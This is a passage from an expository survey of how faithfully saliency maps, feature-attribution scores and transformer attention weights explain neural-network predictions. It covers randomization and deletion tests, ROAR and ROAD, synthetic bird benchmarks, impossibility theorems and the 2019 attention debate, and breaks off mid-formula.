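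Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so the lake should score low both before and after the upper layers are scrambled. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When the researchers randomized a layer in one such network, ResNet-34, the logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should not have changed much either. Most of these researchers helped to invent relevance propagation, which does badly on the scrambling test, but their argument about noise is mathematical and holds regardless. Their point about the lower layers does not explain the result for guided backpropagation, though, because its maps kept their structure even when every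 layer was scrambled.

The scrambling test is most informative about maps that ignore the part of the network that picks the label. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) randomized only that part, the classifier's head, and found that maps computed from activations without gradients barely changed. Such a map may show what the encoder responded to, but it cannot explain why the head chose "western grebe" over "Laysan albatross".

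*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the concern beyond saliency maps. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain activity, because the standard analysis ran thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, with random weights. An uncorrected analysis of the model's activations on 300 film reviews found correlations with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance. A standard statistical correction would remove the correlations, but it would not solve the harder problem of results that are well above chance yet no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

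That demonstration concerns classifiers trained on activations, and for saliency maps the paper relies on earlier work such as Adebayo and colleagues'. For both methods, the paper recommends running the same method on a copy of the network with random weights and reporting only what the trained network adds. This takes little compute because the copy needs no training. The paper also notes that people have altered images so that the map changes arbitrarily while the network's output stays the same, a failure that comparison with a random copy would not reveal.

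### Removing the highlighted pixels

Deletion and insertion tests change the image and leave the network unchanged. The tester removes or restores pixels from highest score to lowest and plots the network's confidence after each step. If the map is right, confidence should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so a good map has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. Petsiuk and colleagues popularized both tests when they introduced RISE.

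These tests can give misleading results when any one of several inputs is enough to produce the label. In the two-input example from the previous section, either input alone keeps the output at 1, so deleting one input at a time would make it look as if neither matters. Adding a third input, x₃, that the function ignores shows how this redundancy affects the curves.

| Ranking, highest first | Output during deletion | Output during insertion |
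|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Deletion produces the same curve whether a map ranks the useless input first or second. Insertion separates those two rankings, but gives full marks to the one that puts the useless input second, above x₂. A tester needs both curves to tell all three rankings apart. If a grebe's eye and beak are each enough for the label, a map that highlighted only the eye would do badly on deletion and well on insertion.

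A more general problem is that removing pixels produces images unlike those the network was trained on, so its confidence may fall because evidence is missing or because the image is unfamiliar. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information, and the first network failed largely because they were unfamiliar.

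Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of each image's top-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the modified images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. Hooker and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features at the top. With retraining, accuracy held until informative features were removed.

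Hooker and colleagues then compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each modified dataset. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random, and usually worse. They also did no better than an edge detector. Averaging scores over noisy copies of an image, as in SmoothGrad, did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from each noisy copy before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the improvement, but noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels.

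One limitation of ROAR, which its inventors acknowledge, is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one the map explains. The retrained network can learn to use evidence that the original did not use. If the eye is removed from every training image, for example, the new network will learn to rely on the beak, and accuracy may not fall until all the interchangeable evidence is gone. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the highlighted pixels contained, which is related to what the original network used but is not the same.

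### The shape of the hole

A less obvious flaw in ROAR is that the holes left by removing pixels can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, the tester blanks it out, and the retrained network learns that a hole on the left means "left". Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak by training a network on only the shapes of the removed regions for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. This leak could explain how a method did worse than random removal, since randomly placed holes carry no information about the class.

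Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all of them together. The filled image looks natural enough that the tester can skip retraining. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware.

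The new filling changed how the methods ranked. With a fixed colour and retraining, the rankings of eight methods when the most important pixels were removed first had a correlation of −0.01 with their rankings when the least important were removed first. With ROAD's filling, the correlation rose to 0.61, or 0.58 without retraining. Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad-style averaging had come last of four variants when the most important pixels were removed first, but now came first in both orders. The holes left by removing its chosen pixels had also revealed the most about the class. SmoothGrad's poor results in the tests by Hooker and colleagues may therefore be due more to ROAR than to SmoothGrad itself, although Rong and colleagues worked mainly with much smaller images.

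ROAD does not correct another bias in ROAR, which tends to give blurry maps higher scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that, for maps from integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and an approximation of SHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better. The researchers suspected that its smoothness helped, so they blurred the maps from their own method, and its score rose to about the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurriness persistently affects scores on both ROAR and ROAD. Removing a solid block of pixels destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered ones, because a network can infer a lone missing pixel from its neighbours. A blurry map can therefore score higher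 without identifying the pixels the network used more accurately.

### A breast scan and four ways to remove a patch

Medical researchers often use these tests without retraining the model, and the result can depend on what replaces the removed parts of the image. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested explanations of a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches by painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the scan's minimum intensity, or using attention masking, which makes the transformer skip them. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for removal in random order and for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout. Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights with gradients across the layers.

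| Removed patches become | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| The scan's minimum intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Skipped (attention masking) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Poolpol and colleagues emphasize that the ranking of methods changes with the filling, but the 95% confidence intervals of the two leaders overlap in every row, so their swap means little. The more important change is in the first column, where black patches make even the best maps look hardly better than chance. The black was darker than anything in the test scans and sharply reduced the network's confidence wherever it was placed. With attention masking, the same two maps are far ahead of random removal, so a hospital that tested only with black patches might have wrongly concluded that no map worked.

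To test how much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from its maps being specific to one class, the researchers averaged the absolute values of its maps across all three classes. Its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Comparing a class-specific method with one that gives the same map for every class is therefore unfair to the second. These results come from 116 test scans and a classifier that was right only 57% of the time, so the methods may rank differently on other networks.

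A deletion test can also be partly circular. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) compared maps for networks that outline the objects in a photograph. The method that scored best on deletion masks squares of the image and records how far the network's confidence falls, which is nearly what the test itself does. It was also the least stable under slight noise or changes in brightness. A gradient method was the most stable, and another gradient method, with broader maps, scored best on insertion.

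### Birds made of parts

Testers can avoid unnatural images if they control how the images are made. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, chosen from a small set of designs. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so the network has already seen birds without beaks, for example. The tester can remove one part at a time, record how far the logit falls, and rank the parts by the size of the fall. The tester then compares this ranking with the map's, which orders the parts by the sum of their pixels' scores.

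This measures what the network responds to, but it still treats the parts as acting separately. If an eye and a beak were each enough to identify the species, removing either would change little and both would count as unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and compensate for it with another test, which uses a list of all the part combinations that identify a species and gives a map full marks if it highlights any one of them.

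The study tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Among methods that work with all three standard networks, integrated gradients did best on average. LIME found the important parts of the image about as well but was poor at estimating how much each mattered. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss parts, probably because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. How the methods compared depended on the network. Every method was weak at ranking the parts by importance, even when it found the right ones.

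The prototype networks that Rudin offered as a readable alternative for images also often gave explanations that did not make sense. Of 1,000 image patches that Hesse and colleagues examined, only 510 touched the same body part as the prototype they supposedly resembled, and 26.3% touched no part of the bird.

### Watermarks that attract attention

Finding unwanted shortcuts is one of the main reasons to use saliency maps. In a well-known case, relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the network was recognizing the watermark instead of the horse. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it.

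One study made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. The networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark. Their score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 when the watermark was still more common on dogs, and fell to 0.79 when it was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the second set scored about 0.89 in both cases.

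The researchers then measured how strongly five methods highlighted the watermarked area relative to the rest of the image. The methods were integrated gradients, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, two versions of relevance propagation, and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the scores, and whether the network had learned to use the watermark explained at most 3%. Even for networks that had never seen a watermark, the maps highlighted the area around it, and an edge detector gave similar pictures. The watermark stood out less in the maps when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

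Clark and colleagues conclude that visual prominence, not usefulness for the task, drives the scores. This doesn't quite show that the maps are unfaithful. A network trained without watermarks may still respond to one, and those networks did become slightly less accurate on watermarked images. A map that highlighted the watermark would then be right, even though the watermark doesn't indicate whether the image shows a cat or a dog. The researchers also took absolute values, which discards the signs that made integrated gradients sensitive to scrambling. The finding is still damaging for anyone using the maps to find shortcuts, because the maps barely differed between the networks that depended on the watermark and those that did not. A more convincing check is to remove the watermark, or put it on pictures of the other class, and see whether the predictions change. The study did not include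 Grad-CAM, LIME or RISE.

### Why a box around the bird does not settle it

Many papers score saliency maps by how well they overlap with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. In one version, the pointing game, a map passes if its highest-scoring point falls inside the box. Such annotations are plentiful and produce a simple number. But, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out, a box around a grebe shows where the bird is, not what the classifier used. If the classifier recognized grebes by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and fail the test, while a map that highlighted the bird would pass and hide the classifier's reliance on water.

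Whether a map highlights the right location can be a fair test of faithfulness when the task rules out other evidence. In Yona and Greenfeld's pairs, the espresso determined the label and the baboon was irrelevant, so an accurate network had to use the espresso. In ordinary photographs, an accurate network may use other evidence. In the breast MRI study, most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant scan, but their deletion scores differed widely. Overlap with a bounding box measures plausibility, and sometimes the network's accuracy, more directly than faithfulness.

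### Which methods hold up

No method does well on every test, and researchers have not tried every method on every test. A dash marks a combination that none of these studies covers.

| Method | Scrambled networks | Removed pixels | Artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes, though noise helps | No better than random on ROAR | — |
| SmoothGrad | Map changes in the label test | Poor on ROAR; good on ROAD when applied to integrated gradients | — |
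| Integrated gradients | Map changes if signs are kept | No better than random on ROAR | Best all-round method on FunnyBirds; highlights watermarks regardless of training |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails on ordinary images, passes on specially built tasks | Poor on ROAR; beats plain and integrated gradients when blurred patches replace pixels | — |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Good on ROAR for small images and on breast MRI | Misses small parts |
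| Relevance propagation | Map changes little | Beats plain and integrated gradients when blurred patches replace pixels | A transformer version does well on FunnyBirds; highlights watermarks regardless of training |
| LIME | — | — | Finds important parts but not their relative importance |
| RISE | — | — | Misses small parts |

Grad-CAM has the most consistent record, although removal tests favor its smooth maps. It is a reasonable way to find roughly which region a convolutional network used, but not details as small as a grebe's eye. Integrated gradients has the most contradictory record, as it is close to useless on ROAR but the best general method on FunnyBirds. One likely reason is that ROAR depends on the exact ranking of individual pixels, while FunnyBirds adds up the scores over a whole beak or wing, which cancels out much of the pixel-level noise. The method's total score for a region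 is therefore probably more reliable than its scores for individual pixels.

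## Can an attribution score predict how a model will behave?

Deletion tests and tests with artificial birds check saliency maps against one network at a time. Theorists have asked what even an exactly calculated score could reveal about a model's behaviour. Their results apply to tables of data as well as images, so they usually use the broader term "feature attributions" for scores on the parts of an input. For example, a loan applicant who sees a large positive score beside "income" might want to know whether earning a little more would raise the model's output.

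### Two models with the same score

A single input is enough to show the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, x = 1. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the input scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Since x is the only input, both methods give it a score of 1 in both models. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88, because g peaks at x = 0.75 and then falls.

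A user who sees only the score cannot tell the two models apart. The answer "yes, a small increase raises the output" is right for f and wrong for g, so a user who answers "yes" 70% of the time is right about f 70% of the time and about g 30% of the time. The two success rates always add up to 100%, as they would for a user who had never seen the score.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this can happen with any method that is both complete and linear. Informally, they make two assumptions. The first is that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour far away, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. The second is that the user's question concerns only a neighbourhood of the input, and that at least part of the baseline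 lies outside it.

The user may then pick any rule for turning scores into a yes-or-no answer. Let P(yes) be the chance that the rule correctly gives "yes", for whichever "yes" model it handles worst, and let P(no) be the same for "no" models. The theorem is that

P(yes) + P(no) ≤ 1

A perfect rule would reach 2, and guessing without looking at the scores already reaches 1.

The proof takes a model for which the right answer is "yes" and adds a correction that depends on only one feature. The correction is zero near the input and −k at the baseline, so the model behaves the same near the input and the right answer is still "yes". By linearity, the new scores are the old ones plus the correction's scores. By completeness, the correction's scores sum to 0 − (−k) = k, all of which goes to the feature it depends on. Since k can be any number, so can that feature's score. For example, raising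 f's value at 0 from 0 to 6 while leaving f unchanged between 0.9 and 1.1 changes the score of x from 1 to −5, though a small increase in x still raises the output. Repeating this for each feature can give a "yes" model and a "no" model identical scores, which leaves the user in the same position as with f and g.

Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but that is a different claim. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity, yet a user may still be unable to answer their question from scores with both properties.

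### Does this happen in practice?

The theorem concerns the worst case, but even a function as simple as the parabola g behaves awkwardly at the baseline. Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the theorem applies to neural networks trained on real data.

How far a score can mislead depends on how curved the model is. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study smooth models and methods that are complete, linear and give zero to any feature the model ignores. They prove that every such score has two parts:

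score = slope at the input × (input − baseline) + score of the remainder

The remainder is the model minus its straight-line approximation. For f, it is zero. For g, the slope at 1 is −1, so the straight-line part of the score is −1. The remainder is −2(x − 1)², which rises from −2 at the baseline to 0 at the input and so adds 2. The total score is 1, which has the wrong sign because the remainder outweighs the slope.

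Taimeskhanov and Garreau also bound the size of the remainder's scores by L × d × M / 2, where L measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the model, d is the number of features, and M is the model's greatest curvature. A 224 × 224 color photograph has more than 150,000 features, so the bound guarantees very little for an image classifier unless the curvature is tiny.

They conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive and propose keeping only linearity. They first define scores for models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then add these scores up to get scores for any continuous model. In the simplest version, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary. This is a cleaner foundation, but it doesn't solve the applicant's problem, because with one feature there is nothing to average over. The score is just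 the output, so f and g both score 1 again.

### Define the question, then query the model

Bilodeau and colleagues argue in their poster that understanding a model is "not well defined without a concrete downstream task". Their examples include finding out how income affects the predicted probability of loan default, and whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Once the user has fixed the task, the simplest approach is to change the input and run the model again. Running f and g at 1.1 immediately answers the question about them. Questions about many possible changes need more runs, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this brute-force approach can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients.

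This seems right for anyone who already has a question, although the user must still decide what to change. A person whose income rises may also change jobs or pay off debts, and erasing a watermark leaves a patch that may be unfamiliar to the network. Querying also doesn't help a user who doesn't yet suspect a problem. Nobody would have thought to remove the photographer's watermark from the horse pictures before a saliency map highlighted it. A map can suggest what to test, and the theorem doesn't rule out that use.

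Attribution scores also have other uses that the theorem doesn't rule out. In a linear model, each score is the weight times the distance from the baseline, so its sign and size predict the effect of a change. If the output of a lender's model never falls as income rises, an above-baseline income gets a positive score only when income raises the output somewhere between the baseline and the applicant's value. For very small changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer, 1 for f and −1 for g, and the theorem doesn't cover the gradient because it isn't a complete method. The gradient can still be wrong about larger changes. At x = 0.7 the slope of g is 0.2, yet raising x to 0.9 lowers the output from 1.12 to 1.08. Some users want to know how a method divides the difference between their own result and that of a stated baseline, and complete scores give this by definition.

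A correct score can also look wrong if the question it is meant to answer is vague. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome being predicted. Suppose one measurement contains a signal plus noise, and another contains only the noise. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so it relies on the second measurement even though that measurement alone predicts nothing. A non-zero score for the second measurement is therefore faithful to the model, and misleads only a user who wanted to learn which measurements are related to the outcome.

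### Different gradients, identical predictions

A gradient answers the question about tiny changes exactly, but the answer depends on which output the user differentiates. Most gradient maps use the logit of one class, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a single logit has no meaning alone. The standard formula that turns logits S into probabilities, called softmax, is

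probability of class i = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

Adding the same amount q to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(q). Logits of 2 for "western grebe" and 0 for "Laysan albatross" give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 7 and 5. The amount can also vary from image to image. If q is three times the brightness of one pixel in the sky, every logit's gradient with respect to that pixel rises by 3, but the probabilities stay the same for every possible image. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions and have quite different gradient maps. The same applies to integrated gradients and SHAP when they explain a logit, because both methods are linear and the scores for q are added to the logit's original scores.

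Explaining the difference between two logits removes this ambiguity, because q cancels there as well, and it also addresses why the network preferred "grebe" to "albatross". Another option is to use the gradients of the training loss, which depends only on the probabilities. But Srinivas and Fleuret show that two networks with almost the same loss everywhere may still have very different loss gradients. A ripple in the loss only 0.001 high can have gradients as large as 10 if it is fine enough. Earlier experiments that they cite showed that people can also deliberately build accurate models whose explanations mislead.

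Logit gradients often outline the object, which is odd if they could look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits of a trained classifier also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like, and that the gradient shows which changes would make the photograph more typical. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by training one network to improve this image model and another to make it worse. They then replaced the pixels with the lowest scores and recorded the loss of accuracy. The gradients of the network with the better image model were better at finding unimportant pixels. They were even better than an ordinary network's own gradients at finding the pixels that the ordinary network did not need.

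This last result supports their hypothesis, but it also raises doubts about the test. A map from a different network contains no information about behavior specific to the ordinary network, so it probably did well by separating objects from backgrounds. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. They also recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy in deletion tests, rather than changes in a logit, because a logit can fall without affecting the prediction.

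### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Users rarely start with a precise question, and they need some way to choose between methods that conflict. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six methods to the same predictions: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the input's value. For a network that predicted COMPAS risk levels from seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. In news stories, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large superpixels, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of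 0.001.

Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which also estimates slopes. Integrated gradients agreed closely with gradient × input, which also multiplies slopes by a distance. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from methods that measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems too pessimistic when a user has a definite question. Someone who wants to know the effect of a tiny increase in g should prefer the gradient's −1 to the 1 from integrated gradients, regardless of which axioms they prefer.

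Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting pairs of explanations to 25 data scientists and researchers. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, participants said the explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. One participant trusted integrated gradients over SmoothGrad because of its axioms, which include the two that Bilodeau and colleagues need for their theorem. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts at work. Seven of them relied on rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested using other measures, such as fidelity to the model. But *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that there are so many measures that users don't know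 which to pick, so using them may not resolve the conflict.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could reduce confusion for users, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly about g, and both would mislead the applicant.

Attribution maps can also conflict between models when the method stays the same. *Signal or noise?* trained several networks to classify heart traces, using the same data but different random starting points. All were accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The study treats this as a failure of consistency, but some of the disagreement may faithfully reflect differences between the networks, because equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of a heartbeat.

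*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two equally good models use such features differently, one relying more on a grebe's eye and the other more on its beak. A faithful ranking must put the eye first for one model and the beak first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. Ranking them as tied isn't an option, because "complete" here means that one of any two features always ranks higher. A computer has checked the proof. As a remedy, the paper proposes averaging SHAP scores over many trained models. The average can show a researcher which features matter across good models in general, but someone refused a loan needs to know about the model the lender used.

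## Do attention weights explain a transformer's output?

Attention weights have a clear advantage over the scores in the last three sections because the network itself computes them and uses them to produce its output. Nobody has to choose a baseline or run a second procedure. People therefore often display the weights as a heat map over a sentence or photograph. But the weights are only one of several quantities in the calculation, and the map leaves out the others.

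### One attention step with three tokens

A transformer keeps one vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which do the same kind of calculation with different learned matrices. A head multiplies each token's vector by three of these matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what kind of information is relevant to the token being updated, the key represents what kind each token holds, and the value is the information that gets passed on. With q for the query, kⱼ for the key of token j, and d for the number of entries in each:

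score of token j = q · kⱼ / √d

weight of token j: αⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σₕ exp(scoreₕ)

output = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

The second line is the softmax formula, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. In the third line, f(xⱼ) is the value of token j multiplied by another learned matrix.

Suppose a head is updating "film" in the text "brilliant film." For simplicity, let the query and keys have one entry each (d = 1), with a query of 1 for "film."

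| Token | Key | Score | Weight | f(x) | Weight × f(x) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | (4, 0) | (0.98, 0) | 0.98 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.18) | 0.18 |
| full stop | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | (0.2, 0) | (0.13, 0) | 0.13 |

The output is the sum of the weighted vectors, (1.11, 0.18). The full stop has two-thirds of the weight, so it would be the brightest token in a heat map of the weights, but it contributes the least to the output.

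The layer adds the outputs of its heads to each token's previous vector (a residual connection), and then a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables of weights for each text. Many classifiers predict the label from the final vector of an extra classification token, and heat maps usually show the weights in that token's row. Language models that generate text instead predict each new token from the vector of the token before it, and no token can attend to later ones.

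### Large weights on tokens that add little

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector, as in the last column of the table. They applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put a lot of weight on the marker that separates two paragraphs, yet changing those weights did not affect its predictions. The lengths explain why, because the marker's f(x) tended to be short where its weight was large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the marker contributed little. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of the lengths of f(x) was 22% of their mean, so the correction is usually much smaller than in the example above.

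Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the lengths in a German-to-English translation model. They matched each English word with the German word that had the longest weighted vector, and in the best layer the alignment error was 25.0%, compared with 29.8% when they used the largest weight. People made the reference alignments, so this tests plausibility more than faithfulness. A vector's length also doesn't reflect its direction. If later layers used only the second coordinate in the example, "film" would be the only token that mattered, even though it has 9% of the weight.

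Kobayashi and colleagues take their result as support for the idea that a head in BERT attends to the separator token when it has nothing useful to add. The softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero. It can get nearly the same effect by putting most of the weight on a token with a short value vector.

Large language models do something similar with the first token of a text, which every later token can attend to. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that many heads put much of their weight on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens were. When they dropped these tokens from the model's memory to save space, its predictions became much worse. Keeping the first four tokens restored the predictions, and replacing those four with line breaks worked almost as well. Such tokens,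 called attention sinks, can therefore be essential to the computation without being evidence for anything in the output. This is also a problem for deletion tests, because removing a sink can ruin the output for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning.

Many heat maps omit the sink and rescale the other weights, which in the example would raise "brilliant" from 24% to 73%. This makes the map easier to read, but it no longer shows that the head put most of its weight on a token that contributes little.

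Vision transformers have a different problem, which is that their attention maps can show bright specks on the background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these specks to a small share of patches, mostly in plain areas such as sky, whose vectors were about ten times as long as the rest. These vectors held less information than usual about their own patch and more about the whole image, which suggests that the network was reusing uninformative patches as storage. The researchers then trained new networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The long vectors disappeared from the patches, and the maps became much smoother.

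Measuring value vectors would not solve this second problem. The token for a bright speck on the water beside a grebe may contribute a lot to the label, but it could be contributing a summary of the bird. The map would then correctly mark the token as important, but it would highlight the water when the information came from the bird.

### The 2019 debate

The best-known argument about attention predates most of this work and concerns older networks. A typical text classifier in 2019 passed the words through a recurrent encoder, which reads them in order and mixes information from each word into the vectors of other words. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of those vectors, and the classifier predicted the label from it.

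Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested the first expectation by comparing the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, the weights had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of leaving out words. On posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. The correlation with gradients for film reviews rose to about 0.65 with a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, which suggests that it had been low largely because the original encoder mixed information between words.

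Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth either, and a long text has many unimportant words whose importance ranking is mostly noise. But that noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and on nearly every dataset these two measures still agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention.

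To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found a set that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights for this review typically changed the output by 0.006. In other cases, such as when a network decided from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, shuffling often changed the output a great deal, probably because a few words were decisive.

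Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, ignoring how those vectors relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the rest of the network again. Removing the vector with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though these networks usually attended to ten or fewer sentence vectors.

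Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in order of importance until the predicted class changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. They compared the order given by the weights with the order given by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. For every network with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the weight order did. Without an encoder, the weights did as well as the gradients or better. Redundancy may partly explain why so many removals were necessary, since any of several sentences might be enough to show that a question is about sports, but it doesn't explain why the gradient order needed fewer.

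Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the replaced weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, and Jain and Wallace had chosen new ones for each text separately, without showing that any network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second network with the following loss:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

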